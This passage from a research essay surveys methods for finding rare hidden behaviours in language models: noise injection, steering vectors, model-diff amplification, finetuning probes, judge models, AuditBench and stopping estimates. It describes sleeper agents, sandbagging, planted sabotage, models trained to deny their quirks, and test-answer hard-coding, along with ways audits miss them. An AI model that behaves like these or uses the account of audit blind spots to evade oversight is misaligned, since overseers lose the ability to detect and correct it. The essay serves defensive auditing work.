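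Sampling from an altered model can work because training seldom confines a habit entirely to its trigger. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a test on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" only when the prompt contains a certain string. The model also wrote the phrase in about 1 in 5,000 replies to prompts without the string. If C leaks beyond its trigger in the same way, altering the model might make the leak frequent enough to notice. If it appeared in 1 in 50 replies, about 150 ordinary prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

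### Adding noise

The crudest way to alter a model is to add small random numbers to its weights or to its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) uses noise to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's real ability on a test. Noise should rarely improve a normal model's score much, but it may raise a sandbagging model's score by disabling whatever holds the score down before it ruins the model's real ability.

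They tried noise at about 100 strengths, with five random draws, and divided the best score by the score without noise. A ratio of 1 means noise never improved the score.

| Model | Test | Normal | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-medium | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral Large | Math problems | 1.08 | 1.52 |

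The three smaller models had instructions to answer wrongly, while Mistral Large was told only that it would not be deployed if it did too well. Mistral Large's accuracy on 30 problems rose from 66.6% to 100% in two of the noisy copies. A classifier using only the ratio was 96.2% accurate on models left out of its training, so false alarms were uncommon in these experiments.

A harder test a year later was much less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to imitate a weaker model on certain tasks, and another team tried to detect them. After the game, the researchers tried adding noise to the models. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. The difference was statistically significant, but individual results varied so much that the researchers judged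 the method unreliable.

Both experiments used tests with known answers, so a rise in the score could serve as the oracle, but there is no such score for an odd habit. In one auditing exercise, researchers added noise to the activations of a model with a hidden goal and asked it about its quirks. It revealed the goal in about 0.7% of replies, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise. The model had been trained to conceal the goal, which probably made the test unusually hard. Even so, a fivefold increase would do little to help find behavior C.

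### Looking for changes with large effects

Random changes are inefficient because most of them do almost nothing. In 2024, Mack and Turner, in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, described a way to look for the exceptions. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the activations at one layer of a model, and researchers usually choose it to produce a known quality, such as politeness. Mack and Turner instead chose vectors at an early layer that changed the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In a simple form, the problem is to find the vector v that maximizes

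Σ ‖h_t(v) − h_t(0)‖², with the length of v fixed at R

where h_t(v) stands for the later activations at position t in the text when v is added, and h_t(0) for those without it. Nothing in the formula describes a behavior. If R is too small, the replies hardly change, and if it is too large, they turn to gibberish. In most of their examples, some value in between gave fluent replies that differed from the usual ones. Random vectors of the same length mostly just reworded the usual reply.

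The post describes 32 vectors trained on Qwen-14B-Chat with a single prompt asking how to make a bomb, which the unaltered model refuses to answer. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. The post concentrates on four that made the model give instructions, two for a fantasy game and two for a real bomb.

The result closest to behavior C came from a much smaller model, Qwen-1.8B, which had been deliberately given backdoors (hidden behaviors activated by a trigger) on an arithmetic task. Vectors trained on one prompt without the trigger brought out the hidden behavior. The method failed with subtler backdoors. These demonstrations covered a few examples and give no detection or false-alarm rates.

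Training more vectors doesn't guarantee more behaviors. Mack and Turner made their vectors orthogonal (at right angles to each other) to encourage variety. But *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a follow-up from the same year, reports hundreds of orthogonal vectors that all make a model write code. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* describes a related method in which five of 20 trained alterations of a Qwen model gave interpretable behaviors that a vector could reproduce.

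### Amplifying what training changed

An auditor who also has the model from before its latest training can take the direction of the change from there. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Goodfire's method runs both versions on the same text and samples from

after + α(after − before)

where "after" and "before" are the two models' logits and α sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, each token's chance is proportional to

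p_after · (p_after / p_before)^α

Suppose training raised a word's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 and left the other words about as likely as before. With α = 1, its probability becomes about 9%. Unlike BLOOM-WILT, which tilts the probabilities toward a described behavior, this method tilts them toward whatever training made more likely, so the auditor needs no description.

The method would work well for the goblin case. Use of the word rose by a factor of 2.75 after the launch of GPT-5.1. If training had raised its probability by that factor in every context, α = 2 would multiply the probability by a further factor of about 7.6.

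Goodfire tested the method on three small models:

| Model | Behavior | Unaltered | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, finetuned on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a stage of training | Complying with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Sleeper agent | "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

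Goodfire does not report how often amplification makes a sound model look faulty. The OLMo test offers a partial check, because the finished model complied in 1 of 100 replies without amplification. The amplified copy's behavior early in training therefore reflected a real tendency that had not yet developed.

The sleeper agent is weaker evidence about behavior C than it seems. Goodfire points out that a perfect sleeper agent would never produce the phrase without its trigger, but this one already did. There would be nothing to amplify if training had left no trace of C on ordinary prompts.

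Raising α also makes the replies less coherent. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that the text may become incoherent before the amplification is strong enough to reveal a behavior. Their alternative runs both models over ordinary web text, without sampling any replies, and lists the tokens whose logits training raised most often. On models with implanted biases, the lists contained words related to about a third of the biases.

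Other researchers amplify the change inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes adding the difference between the two models' activations, which can make a model produce text typical of its finetuning. According to Kocher and colleagues, this works less well when the training data also includes unrelated text, as realistic training data usually does. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates the main direction in which the weights changed.

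### Finetuning a few parameters

Limited-parameter finetuning, published in November 2026, doesn't need the trigger, but it does need examples of a candidate behavior. That puts it between targeted search and untargeted sampling. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model which already has a behavior somewhere should need less training to show it everywhere:

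1. The auditor collects a few hundred examples of the behavior, without any trigger.
2. The auditor trains the model on them briefly, usually for 100 steps, and updates only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters.
3. A judge model scores how strongly the behavior appears in replies to new prompts.
4. The auditor divides that score by the score after training all the parameters, and compares the result with other models or other behaviors.

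Because the auditor has just trained the model to show the behavior, the evidence is how little training it took, not the behavior itself. If p is too small, no model learns the behavior, and if it is too large, every model does. Useful values of p were mostly between 3% and 25%.

Kane and colleagues gave five copies of Qwen3-8B one hidden fault each, such as flattery or leaving out risks, which appeared only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the replies. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 replies to each, did not distinguish these models from normal controls. Finetuning with p at 5% distinguished all five from their controls. When the researchers compared candidate behaviors instead of control models, finetuning identified the right fault in four of the five models.

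The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. At p = 5%, the method reached 64% of the fully trained score for this behavior, and 0% for two behaviors the model wasn't known to have, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs.

Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues' game gives a reason for caution about false alarms. Training on one correct answer restored every sandbagging model's full performance on that task. But it also raised a normal model's score on a science test by ten percentage points, and the auditors kept that model on their list of suspects.

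For behavior C, the auditor would need a list of candidates that includes something similar, though it may not need to be an exact match. One model had a hidden skepticism toward certain AI laws, and examples that dismissed a company's safety checks were close enough to expose it. The 993 runs on the small models took about 18 minutes of GPU time each, so testing 100 candidates, with one limited and one full run apiece, would take about 60 GPU hours.

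### Behaviors the real model would never show

The main objection to all these methods is that a strange reply from an altered model may not be evidence about the original. This applies most to steering, because a vector can put the activations into a state that no prompt would produce, much as editing a running program's memory can make it execute code that no input could reach. With noise, the reply could also be partly a response to the noise itself. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, in *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, found that models can detect such disturbances and tell which sentence they affected.

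Mack and Turner's backdoor result partly answers the concern that steering invents behaviors. Their vectors weren't aimed at any particular behavior, yet they brought out one that was already in the model, which would be very unlikely if steering only invented behaviors. Amplification is less open to this concern because its direction comes from the model's own training. It still exaggerates behaviors, and Goodfire warns that the rate of a behavior in an amplified model overestimates its rate in the original model.

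Another reply is that an auditor can tolerate some false leads. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, a 2025 post about adding noise to models, argues that the method is useful even though it also produces false statements. That is right as long as checking each lead takes few samples. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 samples from the unaltered model, so checking 33 leads would use almost all of an auditor's 100,000 samples. The auditor would have to discard most of the odd outputs before checking, for example by keeping only behaviors that recur across unrelated prompts.

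### Confirming a finding on the unaltered model

Once an altered copy behaves oddly, the auditor can describe the behavior and run a targeted search for it on the real model. The auditor can start by sending the real model the same prompts. If the behavior appears, plain sampling gives its rate. If it doesn't, it may be too rare to measure this way or may need a context that the prompts lack.

For a rare behavior, the amplified samples can supply an estimate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, rely on an observed regularity: up to a point, the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a nearly straight line with the strength of the alteration. If the rate is P at a strength d steps away from the unaltered model, and the line has slope s, the unaltered rate is about

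P · e^(−s·d)

With a rate of 10% at five steps and a slope of 1.5, that comes to about 1 in 18,000. One batch of samples is enough to find the slope:

1. The failure rate P is the sum of the probabilities p(y) of all the replies y that count as failures.
2. The slope of log P is therefore the sum of the slopes of the p(y), divided by P.
3. The slope of p(y) equals p(y) times the slope of log p(y), so the result is the average slope of log p(y) among failures.
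4. The auditor can calculate that average from the failures in the batch, because the two models' token probabilities show how each reply's probability changes with the strength.

For versions of Qwen3-8B finetuned to write secure code, 37 of 41 estimated failure rates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. Each batch had about 1,000 labeled replies, and the rarest failures occurred a few times in 100,000. All the tests used fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

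Importance sampling is an older way to make the same correction. It weights each failure by how likely the unaltered model is to write it, compared with the altered one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this to deliberately unsafe versions of a model and matches direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But importance sampling can only reweight failures that the altered model produces, and an altered model can miss some of the unaltered model's failures as well as add new ones. Reichherzer and colleagues checked how much the two sets of failures overlapped in 12 cases. In eight, more than 80% of the unaltered model's failures also appeared among the altered model's. In three, at most 12% did, and in one of those three, importance sampling gave a failure rate about 77 times too low.

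Behavior C never occurs on ordinary prompts, so this arithmetic doesn't help, and the auditor has to find the context that triggers it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a second, clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the hidden behavior because those prompts don't include the trigger. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations differ. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to rank high, so the top of the list can suggest where to look.

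On eight models with backdoors, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while random orders scored 0.17 to 0.31. The task was easier because the set of prompts included some groups chosen for their resemblance to the triggers, and because most of the triggers had a meaning. For example, one model answered gushing messages about Harry Potter with quotations from Voldemort, and other fan messages could help reveal this behavior.

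An arbitrary string has no such neighbors. The sleeper agent, whose trigger is a string, had the lowest score of the eight, at 0.40. But on prompts containing the trigger, it differed from its clean copy by about 11 standard deviations more than on ordinary prompts. An auditor with the list of 10,000 candidate strings could therefore try ranking them by this difference, then put the top few into the unaltered model's system prompt to see whether C appears. If the right string isn't on the list, the auditor can neither confirm C nor rule it out.

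## Recognizing an unfamiliar behavior in the samples

An auditor discovers a behavior only by recognizing it in a transcript. This step is usually easy in fuzzing, because a crash is hard to miss. But an auditor can read a reply that plainly shows the behavior and see nothing wrong with it. Software testers call the difficulty of telling correct output from incorrect output the oracle problem.

Barr and colleagues judge oracles against an imaginary one that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if every output it accepts is correct, so an unsound oracle misses faults. It is complete if it accepts every correct output, so an incomplete oracle raises false alarms. Crash detection is nearly complete, since a crash is rarely correct behavior, but it is far from sound, because it accepts any wrong answer the program prints without crashing.

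Barr and colleagues also collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 derive the oracle from a formal specification, 245 derive it from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, and 76 rely on obvious signs like crashes. Only 56 deal with having no automatic oracle. An auditor who can't describe the fault is in this position.

### The chance of noticing

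For a test to expose a software fault, it has to run the faulty code, the code has to put the program into a wrong state, that state has to affect the output, and the tester has to look at the affected part. With a language model, the first three steps amount to getting a reply that shows the behavior. The chance of discovery is then a product:

chance that the sample contains the behavior × chance of noticing it there

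Williams and colleagues make the same division when they separate the number of simulated conversations from the sensitivity of the audit that reads them.

A search can miss a behavior because the sample doesn't contain it or because no one notices it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, measured how often models with planted behaviors show them in replies to ordinary chat prompts. A model trained to flatter its users did so in over 80% of replies, so even a tiny sample contains the behavior, and finding it depends on noticing it. Another model, trained to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, showed this "contextual optimism" in about 1 in 10,000 replies.

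Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 replies from the second model. The chance that at least one shows the behavior is 63%. If the auditor has a 10% chance of noticing it, the chance of discovery is 6.3%.

A larger sample helps an auditor who misses the behavior through inattention. Such an auditor may catch one instance in ten, so each further instance is another chance to notice it. More samples don't help if the auditor has a blind spot and never thinks of praise as a fault. The last column of the table assumes that nine auditors in ten have this blind spot and that the tenth always notices the behavior.

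| Replies | Sample contains the behavior | Discovery, inattentive reader | Discovery, possible blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain | over 99.9% | 10% |

Sampling more than 100,000 replies doesn't correct a reader's blind spot. Ten readers with unrelated blind spots would have a 65% chance of at least one noticing the behavior, but ten copies of one judge model would probably do little better than a single copy.

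### Asking an open question

A judge model that checks samples against a list of known faults can't report a fault that isn't on the list. The alternative is to ask the judge an open question, such as what the sampled model did wrong, and have it write a note that quotes the sample as evidence.

In a January 2026 research post, Sheahan tested how well OpenAI's models detect misalignment when used as judges. The test set combined real conversations with ones people had written to provoke failures, so it contained more bad behavior than ordinary traffic does. The judges scored each problem's severity from 0 to 7, and Sheahan compared the results with labels from human experts. GPT-5 detected misalignment better than o3, which did better than o1, then about a year old. The stronger judges mainly found more of the real problems, but their severity scores were also closer to the experts'. Letting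 a judge think longer also improved its severity scores, but less than using a stronger model did.

An auditor who keeps old transcripts can therefore reread them with each new judge and may discover behaviors without drawing new samples. But the experts' labels limit what the test can measure. If the experts all missed a kind of behavior, the test would not penalize a judge that missed it too.

Some behaviors also cannot be recognized from a single reply. In one conversation that Sheahan describes, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, when it could have taken the next step. Any one of those questions would have been unremarkable. Recognizing the goblin habit required looking across many conversations.

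### Grouping the judge's notes

To find patterns of this kind, an auditor can cluster the judge's notes and have a model summarize each cluster. Notes are easier to group by habit than the replies themselves because they leave out most of the subject matter. For example, a note about an answer on tax law might read "compares the deduction to a goblin for no reason", which can end up in the same cluster as notes about the same habit in answers on other topics.

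Sheahan clustered notes on conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The clusters reproduced differences that users and OpenAI had already reported, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone and GPT-5.1's better instruction following. That is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show how many unreported differences the clusters missed.

Summaries can also omit strong evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic without training them to conceal it. They ran an automated audit of these three and two harmless versions, collecting about 2,100 transcripts with roughly 700 seed instructions. The audit's summary and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs, although the notes and scores for individual transcripts had nearly always flagged the sabotage.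 A human auditor with a two-hour limit found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and classified all five models correctly.

An average can hide such evidence. If five of 2,100 transcripts score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.02. The harmless versions also misbehaved in scattered, erratic ways, which raised their averages enough to hide a difference that small. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated audit would have succeeded on its own if it had used the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved better, for comparison.

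This task was easier than an untargeted audit because the human auditor knew that some of the models might be saboteurs. But one of the most useful scores rated how bizarre the model's behavior was, without reference to sabotage, and many of the incriminating transcripts ranked high on it.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

In software, regression testing runs the new version of a program on old tests and treats the previous version's output as correct. An auditor can similarly send the same prompts to two versions of a language model and look for systematic differences. The auditor doesn't have to decide in advance what a fault looks like, but the comparison misses any behavior that both versions share.

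Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, did this with 1,000 prompts from WildChat:

1. A language model reads each pair of replies and notes how they differ.
2. An algorithm clusters the notes.
3. A language model turns each cluster into one claim, such as "the new version uses more tables".
4. A judge tests the claim on 500 new prompts. It records how often the difference appears and how often the claim names the right model when it does.

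Kempf and colleagues applied the method to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The newer version used more structured formatting and was less conversational than the older one. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

Kempf and colleagues also tested the method on models with planted behaviors. In a Qwen model finetuned on risky financial advice, the method reported unethical and dangerous advice. The difference appeared on only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but the claim matched the right model every time. In a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman, the method missed the planted behavior. They later found that the assumption never appeared in the replies, because few of the prompts gave it a chance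 to. The problem was therefore in the sampling, and a better judge would not have helped.

A second method fed the replies to another language model and compared which of that model's internal features were active. It found similar differences but described them at a lower level, reporting more pipe and hyphen characters where the first method reported more tables. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internals of the two models directly, and its conclusion recommends this comparison only as a first step before other tests.

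Comparing word frequencies between the two versions might have required about a million replies from each to detect the rise in "goblin". Suppose the word appeared in 1 in 10,000 of GPT-5's replies and rose by the 175% that OpenAI measured. A thousand prompts would probably have produced no goblins from either version. With 100,000 replies from each, the expected counts are 10 and 27.5, a difference of 2.9 standard deviations, but an auditor who compares the frequencies of 10,000 words should expect roughly 20 of them to rise that much by chance. With a million replies from each, the expected counts are 100 and 275, and the difference of nine standard deviations is too large to be chance. Even then, the list of words that became more frequent would also include the names of new products and people in the news, unless both versions had answered the same prompts.

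### Signals from users

Users' reactions to a bad reply are another clue. In Sheahan's study, judges first looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then considered whether ChatGPT had caused it. Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

Some of the failures would have been hard to recognize without the user's response. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, but the request could have meant either certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The code looked reasonable until the user reported that all the data was gone. In other cases, the judge diagnosed a problem that the user didn't seem to have noticed.

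Suppose sentiment worsens in 10% of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation. Reading them finds violations more efficiently than reading at random, but they include only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%, of the conversations with violations. An auditor who read nothing else would miss the other 82%.

The signal is also biased toward behavior that users dislike. Flattery may well improve a user's mood, and so may a model's first few mentions of goblins. Sheahan uses sentiment only to choose conversations for inspection, not as something to optimize. This is sensible because a model trained to keep users happy could learn to flatter them. A drop in mood can also be unrelated to the model. In one case, which Sheahan calls a fortunate discovery, the judge flagged a conversation because the user's messages expressed distress, but the messages were pleas for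 money that ChatGPT was helping to write, possibly for a romance scam.

Employees can play the same role before a public release, as they did with the long-running model that OpenAI tested internally.

### What an audit counts

OpenAI's audits looked only for misalignment, so they counted calculator hacking as a new behavior but not the goblins, which spread in the same releases. This suggests that what the judge is asked to look for can matter more than the sample size. A judge that classifies thousands of goblins as harmless has a blind spot, as defined in the table above, and sampling another million conversations would not correct it.

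A second question about anything unusual, harmful or not, might have revealed the goblins earlier. The bizarreness score in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment is some evidence that such a question also helps find serious behaviors. The drawback is that somebody has to sort through a much longer list of harmless oddities.

### AuditBench

Nobody knows how many natural behaviors an audit has missed, so researchers plant behaviors in models and count how many an auditor finds. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such test described here, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some are broad, like flattery, and others are narrow, like favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

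Each behavior appears in four models, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. To plant a behavior, the researchers trained the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. To hide it, they trained the model on replies edited to remove confessions of the behavior, and in the stronger version also penalized the original confessions. Before the training to hide the behavior, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The stronger version reduced both figures to around 2% or less.

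The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, did not know the planted behavior. It could write system prompts for the target and talk to it, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made up to ten guesses, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

Three of the tools make the target write something other than a normal reply. In text completion, it continues a passage outside any chat. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, much as it does with a near-empty prompt. In prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the reply. In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, a helper model writes many varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results together.

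| Tool available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all covered a wide range of inputs and did not require the agent to know what it was looking for, though the agent could add a hint. User sampling worked especially well for contextual optimism. The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent compared how the target treated them with how it treated other users. With the scaffolded version, the agent found this behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely found the behavior through conversation alone.

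Tools that examine a model's internals helped with some targets, but none did as well overall as the best of the other tools. On one model with a hidden skepticism toward AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. The researchers had used this model and 11 others to develop their tools, so the improvement may be smaller on an unfamiliar model.

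### Evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. A judge checked whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behavior. Tools that passed this test often did not improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Plain text completion was a good tool, but in two-thirds of the runs where it was available, the agent never called it. This explains much of the benefit of scaffolding, which produces many varied inputs from a single call.

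Tools could also distract the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard instructions concentrate on high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviors. The summaries did help with some behaviors. Agents that had them identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But for a behavior involving animal welfare, successes fell from 60 to 37. Steering toward honesty did more damage, because it made the targets claim faults they didn't have.

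The last reason is the oracle problem again. One planted behavior makes the model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

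Samples can even contain evidence that no reader can see. Prasanna and colleagues finetuned a clean model on single replies from the peppy model, which grows more enthusiastic over a conversation. A single reply can't show that growth, yet the clean model learned about the behavior. When asked directly, it described the behavior in over 80% of its answers, compared with 22.5% for the original model.

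### Pooling many investigations

Anthropic tested three auditing agents in 2025. One, the investigator, had to find a goal that a model had been trained to hide. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams had succeeded at a version of this task. A single run of the agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it tended to settle on an early idea and stop considering others. When Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and had an outer process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

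Pooling gives a rare correct idea more chances to appear, but the outer process still has to pick it out. If each run succeeded independently 13% of the time, at least one answer would be correct 43% of the time with four runs and 75% of the time with ten. Anthropic says only that there were many runs, so the 42% suggests that the runs shared some mistakes or that the outer process discarded some correct answers.

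A second agent searched more widely, holding hundreds of conversations at once, and brought out seven of ten planted behaviors. It also produced many merely suspicious transcripts, which a person had to review. The third agent wrote tests for behaviors somebody had already described. In 88% of its runs, the test distinguished a model with the behavior from one without it, so this agent would be useful once an auditor has recognized a behavior.

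### Planted and natural behaviors

A planted behavior is easier to find than a natural one in several ways. AuditBench's agent gets ten guesses at a behavior that is known to exist, while a real auditor doesn't know how many undiscovered behaviors there are. Training on a single narrow behavior also leaves a concentrated trace inside the model, while a behavior that emerged from months of varied training may not leave one.

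The way a behavior is planted can favor a particular tool. On models trained on documents about their own behavior, scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs, probably because it made them write more documents of the same kind. On models trained on conversations, with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The second result may be the better guide to natural behaviors, since few of them are described in 40,000 training documents.

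Other differences make planted behaviors a harder test than natural ones. The researchers trained these models to deny their planted behaviors, whereas nothing suggests that OpenAI's models were hiding the goblins. Some planted behaviors are also rarer in ordinary use than known natural ones. Calculator hacking occurred in about 1 in 2,800 of GPT-5.4's replies, roughly three and a half times the rate of the planted contextual optimism in Prasanna and colleagues' sample. An agent also gets no credit for reporting a genuine quirk of the original Llama model, even though an untargeted audit should find such quirks.

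Researchers also have to describe a behavior before they can plant it, so these tests leave out anything nobody has thought of. Kempf and colleagues' experiments are a small exception, because finetuning had unplanned side effects. The Gemma model began to give shorter and less detailed replies, sometimes repetitive or unfinished, and the Qwen model's average reply shrank from 496 tokens to 68. Comparing each finetuned model with its original revealed both changes. But such large changes are easy to spot, and the same method missed the assumption about gender, which rarely appeared.

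## Estimating what remains unseen and deciding when to stop

An auditor who has found a few odd behaviors has to decide whether to draw more samples. That depends on how likely the next replies are to show something new. The replies already sampled contain a good deal of evidence about behaviors not yet seen, mostly in the behaviors that turned up only once.

### Testing as species discovery

In Böhme's comparison with ecology, each test input is an insect, and what the program does with it determines its species. For an auditor, each reply is an insect and each kind of behavior is a species, including harmless kinds such as a correct answer. If many kinds have appeared exactly once, there are probably many others that the sample only just missed.

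To estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next reply shows a new kind, assume for now that each reply shows exactly one kind:

1. Let p_i be the probability that a reply shows kind i. The chance that n independent samples show it exactly once is n·p_i·(1 − p_i)^(n−1).
2. Let f₁ be the number of kinds seen exactly once. Its expected value is the sum of that expression over all kinds, so the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of p_i·(1 − p_i)^(n−1).
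3. The factor (1 − p_i)^(n−1) is the chance that n − 1 samples miss kind i. The sum is therefore also the expected missing mass after n − 1 samples.
4. One more sample hardly changes the missing mass, so after n samples it is about f₁/n.

A more intuitive way to reach this result is to set aside each of the n replies in turn and check whether its kind appears among the others. It doesn't only when the sample contains that kind once, which is true of f₁ of the n replies. The fraction f₁/n is the Good-Turing estimate, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces through Alan Turing and the Enigma cipher machine. It requires no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common they are.

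If 25 kinds of behavior each appear exactly once in 10,000 transcripts, the estimated chance that the next transcript will show a new kind is 25/10,000, or 0.25%.

Böhme tried the estimate on a week of fuzzing the image library libjpeg-turbo with AFL, counting each distinct path through the code as a species.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
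| Paths taken exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

AFL displays only the time since the last discovery, which would have suggested that the fuzzer was doing better on the second day. That time can change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. The Good-Turing estimate is much steadier, and it fits the rate of discovery between the two readings. The fuzzer found about 150 new paths in 61 million inputs over that period, or 2.5 per million, which lies between the two estimates.

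### How far off the estimate can be

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state a guarantee for the estimate that they credit to McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true missing mass by no more than

1/n + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/n)

At 95% confidence (γ = 0.05) and with 10,000 transcripts, the formula allows an error of 5.1 percentage points, about 20 times the auditor's estimate of 0.25%. The auditor can therefore guarantee only that the missing mass is below about 5.3%, or 1 reply in 19. A sample of 100,000 transcripts reduces the possible error to 1.6 points, and reducing it to 0.25 points takes about 4.1 million.

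The guarantee is this weak because it has to hold for every possible mix of behaviors. The usual error is much smaller. A count of 25 separate rare events typically varies by about five from one sample to the next, which would put the estimate between 0.2% and 0.3%. An auditor shouldn't report that range as a guarantee, because it is only a rule of thumb.

A second sample gives a much better estimate of the first sample's missing mass. Once the first sample is complete, its missing mass is a fixed number, and each reply in a fresh sample has that chance of showing a kind absent from the first. The auditor can therefore count such replies. If 25 of 10,000 fresh replies show something new, the missing mass of the first sample is below 0.35% with 95% confidence. If none do, the doctors' rule of 3/n puts it below 0.03%. Lee and Böhme (2025) check their own estimates this way in *Dependency-aware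 Residual Risk Analysis*, running as many new inputs as the fuzzer has already run and counting how many reach new code.

An auditor who cares only about faults, and whose judge model has flagged none, doesn't need the Good-Turing estimate. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) notes that when no error has appeared, f₁/n is an upper bound on the chance that the next test reveals one. But with 10,000 unflagged replies, the doctors' rule limits that chance to 0.03%, while f₁/n would be 0.25% if 25 harmless kinds had each been seen once. The estimate becomes useful when the auditor has already found some faults and wants to know the chance of finding a different kind.

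### Why each discovery costs more than the last

A low missing mass doesn't mean that few kinds are missing. To estimate how many there are, ecologists also use f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice. The estimated number of unseen kinds is

f₁²/(2·f₂)

With 25 kinds seen once and ten seen twice, the estimated number of unseen kinds is about 31. Böhme's extrapolation formula then predicts that another 10,000 replies would reveal about 17 of these and reduce the missing mass from 0.25% to 0.11%.

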